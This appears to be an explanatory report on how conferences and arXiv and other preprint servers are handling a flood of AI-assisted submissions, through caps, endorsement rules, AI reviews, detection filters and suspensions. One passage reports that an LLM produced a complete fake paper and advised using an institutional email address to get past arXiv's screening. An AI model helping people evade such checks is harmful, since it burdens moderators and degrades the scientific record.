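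NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share submissions with any LLM it has not approved, and is running an experiment with an approved one. Volunteers review some papers unaided, some with an LLM they can question freely, and some with an LLM and structured guidance. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which method produced them. The system logs every exchange, so the experiment should show both how reviewers use the LLM and how it affects their reviews.

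*Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) also announces clearer limits on AI in reviewing for FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The conference barred authors from using LLM-generated text in 2026 but will now allow it if they disclose it and take full responsibility for it.

### Limits, videos and fees

Other rules are meant to reduce the number of papers. ICLR now limits each author to 20 submissions, and to one submission if none of its authors is qualified to review. The limit of 20 will do little by itself, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026. The one-paper limit affects more people, but it would have removed at most 8% of that year's submissions, since only about 40% of papers with no qualified reviewer among their authors came from people who submitted several. ICLR acknowledges that this limit also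 gives newcomers a reason to add a senior researcher who contributed nothing. If STOC's figure of 60,000 is right, submissions tripled despite both limits.

STOC allows five papers per author and has made larger changes to how it reviews them. Authors must give their names and post the paper publicly. The committee hopes authors will take more care over public work that carries their names. Public papers also raise fewer confidentiality problems when reviewers give them to an LLM, which STOC permits if the authors consent. But STOC has given up anonymous review, which protects unknown authors, at a time when reviewers may be tempted to rely more on names because polished writing has become easy to produce.

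Unusually, STOC requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the speaker must appear on screen and cover the context, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. It would take at least 555 hours to play 1,665 of these videos, but reviewers don't have to watch them. Reviewers may still reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

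Making a video restores some of the effort that writing used to take, and it tests whether the authors understand their own theorem, which a proof checker cannot do. It also suits a conference where accepted authors will have to give a talk anyway. But a correct and important proof could be rejected because its author explains it badly. STOC will ignore production quality, but nervous speakers and those with weak spoken English will still be at a disadvantage, and an LLM cannot help them as it can with their writing. The limits and videos did not keep submissions below the committee's forecast. Their effect on quality is still unknown because STOC will not announce its decisions until February 2027.

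Another option is the rising fee that the *Organization Science* task force suggested. The money could pay for reviewing, but the fee would hardly deter an author whose university pays a bonus for each publication. A strong reason to prefer a cap is that it applies to rich and poor authors alike.

### Official AI reviews

Conferences could also follow AAAI and add an AI review to every paper. The best argument for this is that reviewers already use AI, often secretly and with whatever tool they have. An official system is at least visible and the same for everyone, and its developers can test it. It also costs so little that a conference could afford to run it on 60,000 papers. It would help most with checking calculations and experiments, which the AAAI system did best and a tired reviewer might skip.

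The best argument against adding an AI review is that an overworked committee may come to rely on it in place of human reviews. The AAAI system was weakest at judging whether a result is new or important, which is most of what a selective conference has to decide. Human reviewers make different mistakes from one another, but if the same AI system reviews every paper, it will make the same kinds of mistakes on all of them, and authors will learn to write for it.

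Researchers are divided over official AI-generated reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support them. In the later ICML survey, 54% supported trying them in some form and 30% were opposed. Opinion may have shifted, but the ICML question was about a labelled trial alongside human reviews, and more than half of those in favour wanted authors to be able to opt in.

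In 2026, STOC offered authors AI feedback on their papers before submission, on terms that barred anyone from storing the papers or training a model on them. This seems the least risky use of AI, because authors can fix real errors, ignore mistaken objections and keep the exchange private from the people who will judge the paper. It could spare reviewers some faulty proofs, but it would not reduce the number of papers they read.

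## How arXiv screens submissions and whether it is keeping up

In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 papers, nearly twice as many as NeurIPS received for its 2025 conference. arXiv's volunteer moderators decide whether a paper looks like research that belongs on the server, but they don't judge whether its results are right.

### From registration to announcement

A first-time author needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. The endorser vouches that the newcomer belongs to the research community but does not confirm that the paper is correct.

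Software checks each paper after the author uploads it. According to *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, the filter that sorts papers by type uses only the title and abstract, and a person decides what to do with anything it flags. arXiv also uses an algorithm to find papers that may contain unchecked AI output (CERN Courier, 2026). Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv in 1991, told Singh (2025) that he was building further filters to check how dense the text is, how it uses very common words, and whether it has slide-style bullet points or traces of machine translation. Ginsparg wants these filters to pick out papers for a closer look, since many authors have good reasons to use an LLM on their prose.

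The paper then goes to a volunteer moderator, an expert with the highest degree in the field. Moderators check that the author has chosen the right category, that the paper is complete and carefully prepared, and that it contains original research of interest to the field. They turn away submissions such as course projects, research proposals and plagiarised text. If a moderator or one of the tools flags a possible problem, arXiv puts the paper on hold, and it eventually rejects many of the papers it holds.

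Authors can appeal, but arXiv gives no feedback on its decisions, and the senior academics who hear appeals seldom overrule a moderator on content. arXiv may ask an author to publish the paper in a journal first, but that may not be enough. In one dispute, arXiv wanted to put a paper in general physics, a category moderators often use for weak work, and kept it out of astrophysics even after *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society* had published it.

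No one reruns analyses or checks proofs line by line when screening arXiv submissions. Ginsparg calls the usual check "the one look approximation to peer review". An experienced moderator could often tell from a glance at the abstract whether the author knew the field's literature and methods. A paper claiming that Einstein was wrong would fail if its author showed no sign of knowing why physicists think otherwise. Moderation was never meant to catch false results, so the presence of one on arXiv does not mean that moderation has failed.

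LLMs make skimming abstracts look like a less reliable way to screen papers. Ginsparg told Singh that the abstract and even single paragraphs of an AI-written paper could look reasonable, and that a moderator might see the problem only by following the argument. Some of these papers make grand claims at the start and never return to them. Moderators used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day, and following the argument in that many papers would take far longer.

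### Twice as many papers in two years

arXiv gave its figures in October when it announced its newest rule. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported the totals for 2016, 2024 and 2026 in the table below, and Singh had the total for 2025 from Ginsparg.

| Month | Submissions | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | – |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
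| September 2025 | About 26,000 | 26% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 55% |

Submissions took eight years to double and then doubled again in two. The September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or 22 for every 100 submissions. In all of 2023 there were 30,000 tickets, or about 14 for every 100 submissions, so the average paper seems to create more work than it used to. arXiv had 205 moderators and 21 staff in 2023. If the number of moderators had not changed, each would have had about 200 papers to look at in September 2026, up from 85 in an average month of 2023.

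The rejection rate has also climbed sharply since 2023, according to Singh, after long being low and steady. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that holds had risen even faster than rejections, but the article gives no percentages for either rise. A hold takes more work than a quick acceptance or rejection because someone has to come back to the paper.

Reports differ about where submissions grew most. Gault (2026) writes that computer science submissions sextupled in two years, while the biologist Avasthi (2026) says this was true only of arXiv's AI category, one of several dozen within computer science. Avasthi is almost certainly right. Even if every arXiv submission in September 2026 was in computer science, sixfold growth would mean the field had at most 6,727 submissions in September 2024. But *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* estimates that about 153,000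 computer science papers were posted in 2025, or nearly 13,000 a month. Monthly submissions are unlikely to have doubled between September 2024 and 2025, then tripled by September 2026.

Even the AI category's growth may partly reflect authors now choosing "artificial intelligence" for papers they would once have put under machine learning. Machine learning grew by 18% a year both from 2022 to 2024 and from 2024 to 2026, according to paulgp's economics newsletter.

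Counts for small categories can also depend on whether a search uses each paper's original date or its most recent one. Searching by the most recent date moves every revised paper into a later month, which can make the latest months look busier than they were. Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, noticed that arXiv offers both options after having an AI agent repeat a search from the blog Not Even Wrong. The blog had reported that submissions in theoretical high-energy physics rose from 780 in December 2024 to 1,192 in December 2025, and speculated about AI-generated papers. arXiv's own monthly totals count new submissions and do not have this problem.

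### Peer review first for surveys and position papers

arXiv made five changes to its rules in the year to October 2026. The first came on October 31, 2025, and covered only computer science. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that survey articles, which summarise earlier research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion, must pass peer review at a journal or conference before authors can post them. Authors have to supply proof. arXiv described this as a change of practice and not a new rule, according to The Decoder, because surveys and position papers had never been on its list of accepted content and moderators had let them in at their own discretion. It said it might do the same in other fields.

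The reason was a flood of AI-written surveys, which are easy to produce with an LLM because they require no experiments. arXiv published no numbers, so Yanai Elazar and Maria Antoniak tried to provide them in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* They labelled 200 computer science papers by hand as reviews (surveys and position papers) or other research, and chose an LLM that could accurately tell the two apart. They then ran it on many thousands of arXiv papers from 2020 to 2025, and used Pangram and a mixture estimate to measure AI text in the titles and abstracts of each group.

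AI text was more common in review articles. In 2025 Pangram flagged 43.3% of them and 23.3% of other computer science papers, and the mixture estimates were 28.2% and 18.9%. But there were only about 12,000 reviews that year, compared with 141,000 other papers. Elazar and Antoniak put the number of AI-written papers at 4,783 among the reviews and 26,801 among the rest, almost six times as many. Multiplying Pangram's rates by the totals gives somewhat higher numbers, about 5,200 and 33,000, but a similar ratio. A ban on unreviewed surveys would therefore not affect most AI-written papers.

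The ban also affects some subjects far more than others. Reviews made up 59.7% of papers on safety research, 49.2% of those in Computers and Society, where scholars often argue from existing literature, and 2.4% of those in Computer Vision.

Their figures have two weaknesses. First, an abstract can be AI-written when the paper is not. Pangram flagged the full text of only 57.9% of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged. When the researchers used full texts from 2025, the rates were lower, at 26% for reviews and 16% for other papers. Second, they had only papers that arXiv had posted, because their requests for data on rejected submissions failed. If moderators were already rejecting large numbers of AI-written surveys, the rule could have saved them more work than these figures indicate.

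The rule saves moderators time on every survey, whoever wrote it, because they can reject it without reading it, and surveys are more likely than ordinary papers to be AI-written. Elazar and Antoniak therefore go a little far when they conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time. But it could never have done much to reduce the total number of AI-written papers, and more than half of the surveys it shut out in a year like 2025 would have passed Pangram as human-written.

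### Endorsement for every newcomer

Until January 2026, an email address from a university or research institute was enough to qualify a new author. Ginsparg had seen how easily people could get round this when his son asked an LLM how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In less than five minutes, the model wrote a complete paper with an abstract, figures and references, explained how to submit it to arXiv, and advised registering with an institutional email address. Alumni and hospital staff often have such addresses, so an address is weak evidence that a person does research.

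Since January 21, first-time authors have needed a personal endorsement from an established author in their field, whatever their email address. People who have already posted in the same section are exempt. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Ginsparg had told Singh that the surge came mainly from new submitters.

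The endorsement rule does not seem to have kept new people away. Contaldi found that additional authors accounted for most of the recent growth in mathematics papers. Some of them will have been co-authors, who need no endorsement because somebody else submits the paper. The rule may still have stopped many poor papers, which the counts would not include.

The endorsement requirement can hurt people without contacts. A doctoral student can usually ask a supervisor, but someone outside a university may know nobody who qualifies. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher argues that endorsement puts some groups at a disadvantage and proposes that arXiv accept unendorsed papers provisionally until its staff can look at them. The researcher had told arXiv about a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". Most independent researchers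 already needed an endorser before January because they had no institutional address. The new rule removed an advantage that others had over them but did not make their position easier. A provisional queue would be fairer to them, but it would give arXiv's staff more papers to read.

### A full English text

In February 2026 arXiv began to require a full English version of every paper; previously an English abstract was enough. According to Slator, arXiv says this will help papers reach more readers, since English is the main language of science. arXiv accepts machine translations if they are faithful to the original.

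Requiring English also lets any moderator in a field read any paper in it, but most papers were already in English, so the rule can't have saved much work. Critics see the rule as a soft ban on publishing in other languages. They also doubt that automatic translation is precise enough for mathematics, where a small change can make a theorem false. Authors have to check the translation, and those who read English poorly may miss such a mistake.

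arXiv's rule allowing machine translation into English is in some tension with its search for AI text. If a French mathematician writes a paper unaided and has an LLM translate it, the English version will be full of the model's wording. Ginsparg's filters check for traces of machine translation because these can reveal paragraphs pasted in from elsewhere. A moderator who sees such a flag needs to know that arXiv told the author a machine translation was acceptable.

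### A year's suspension

In May arXiv announced that it would suspend authors for a year if their papers contained unchecked AI output (Semafor, *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals*, 2026). arXiv lets authors use LLMs if they report any significant use, and it holds everyone who signs a paper responsible for all of its contents. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the suspension enforces policies arXiv already had.

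The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked the model's output. Examples include invented references and leftover chatbot notes, such as an instruction to insert the actual experimental results. According to Particle News, a moderator has to document the problem and a section chair has to confirm it. Authors can appeal. After the year, some authors can post only papers that have passed peer review, usually until they have submitted three.

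arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, but only if they agreed to be on the paper. It has had cases in which strangers added a large research collaboration to a paper without telling it. If one member of a team of thousands submits a bad paper without clearance, arXiv will leave the main punishment to the collaboration, though it may suspend that person too.

Sigurðsson says the penalty is largely meant to stop newcomers and bad actors from trying again and again. That aim is sensible, because without the penalty a rejected author loses nothing by sending another paper the next day. The high threshold also protects authors from the errors of AI detectors, since a person can confirm that a reference is invented.

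Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that research integrity experts welcomed the suspension but doubted that arXiv could enforce it widely. The likely number of cases supports their doubt. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.39% of the references in arXiv preprints were invented by August 2025. At that rate, a month's 26,000 papers would contain roughly 4,500 invented references, assuming about 44 references per paper, the average across the collections they studied. Even if that estimate is too high and some papers contain several invented references, arXiv could have a thousand or more cases to confirm each month.

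A specialist quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) said that arXiv exists to share papers quickly and freely, not to check their quality. The suspension also misses anyone who deletes the model's notes and looks up the references. The Next Web comments that subtler problems need peer review and institutional oversight.

### Two submissions a month

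The broadest rule, in effect since October 1, lets each person submit two papers per calendar month across all categories. A person can also have no more than three papers awaiting a decision at any time, a limit that dates from 2024, according to theHigherGeometer (2026). Rejected papers count toward the monthly limit because moderators spend time on them too, but papers that the author withdraws before they appear do not. Revised versions have a separate limit of one a week, which starts after the fifth version.

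Boboris says there used to be a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and moderators restricted the few who far exceeded it. With AI, nobody knows what a reasonable limit is. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Its moderators have been getting thin papers on narrow questions, single studies split into several papers, and dense AI-written papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that a fairly small share of authors submits many low-quality papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, good papers can wait for days or weeks.

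Avasthi has made the fullest case against the cap, in a post that Claude helped to organise. Avasthi argues that if a small share of authors causes the trouble, arXiv should restrict those authors rather than everyone. The cap also restricts a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years, or a student who wants to post the chapters of a thesis. One mistaken rejection uses up half of an author's monthly allowance. A paper mill can avoid the cap by having a different person submit each paper. arXiv itself advises co-authors to agree on who will submit, and telescoper expects large collaborations to do so.

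The cap is therefore strictest for people who write alone, since they have no co-author to submit for them. Contaldi found a sharp rise in single-author papers in mathematics, which suggests that the cap affects some of the authors whose output AI has increased most. But some of these authors are doing good work quickly, and arXiv cannot distinguish them from the rest by counting papers.

Avasthi proposes using better software instead. Authors would attach their raw data, code and a record of what AI did, and machines would check whether the statistics follow from the data. Papers that passed could appear quickly, and the rest would wait for a person to check them. This is attractive for experimental work, but much of arXiv is theory, which may have no data to attach. Sigurðsson had already explained in July why arXiv cannot simply switch to such tools. Many exist, but testing them and building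 them into a working system takes a lot of effort, and they soon go out of date as AI improves and authors adapt.

Avasthi also objects to the idea that a paper must be polished before its author can share it. A negative result or a single figure with its data may be useful to another laboratory, and preprint servers let scientists share work that no journal would publish. arXiv, however, asks for work that is complete and ready to share, and hopes that the cap will lead authors to submit only their best. The two positions were compatible when small papers were rare. Now that a model can turn every minor result into a paper, arXiv has to choose between the two positions or find enough moderators to read all the submissions.

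### The first month under the cap

Submissions to arXiv rose to a record 42,152 in October, the cap's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, which had the same number of weekdays. Submissions had grown by an average of 3.7% a month over the previous year, so October's rise was about what one would have expected without a cap.

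The total of 42,152 submissions doesn't necessarily mean the limit failed. If arXiv applied the limit strictly, those submissions must have come from at least 21,076 people, and a limit on each person does not stop growth that comes from additional authors. Some prolific authors may also have asked their co-authors to submit. October is often a busy month too, and October 2023 set what was then the monthly record.

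The problem Dietterich described was that the heaviest submitters took up moderators' time, so a better test would be whether they now take up less of it. The monthly total doesn't measure this. More useful figures would be the number of holds, the number of support tickets, the wait before a paper appears, and the number of people who had been sending more than two papers a month.

On the evidence so far, arXiv is not keeping up. It still posts tens of thousands of papers a month, but good papers wait longer, tickets have grown faster than submissions, and its staff describe the latest rule as a way to gain time. None of the five changes has visibly slowed the growth.

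### Other preprint servers

Smaller servers have had similar trouble and have fewer people to deal with it. SocArXiv, which covers the social sciences, stopped taking most papers about AI in November 2025. Its director writes that the pause lasted about three months and was meant to relieve moderators and give them time to draft an AI policy (Cohen, 2026). The server still accepted 355 new papers in the 30 days to mid-February, 37% above the 2025 pace, and was rejecting a much larger share than before. Every moderator looks at every incoming paper because the server has no software to send each one to a specialist.

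engrXiv (2025), an engineering server, declined roughly half of its submissions in 2025. Its moderators compare the papers they receive to AI-generated pictures of people with six fingers, since both look plausible until one examines them.

The increase varies by server. paulgp compared how fast several collections of working papers grew before and after 2024 and found that most had sped up only slightly. SSRN, the social science server, was the clear exception. It also had by far the highest rate of invented references in Zhao and colleagues' estimates. The servers cover different fields, so screening may explain only part of that difference.
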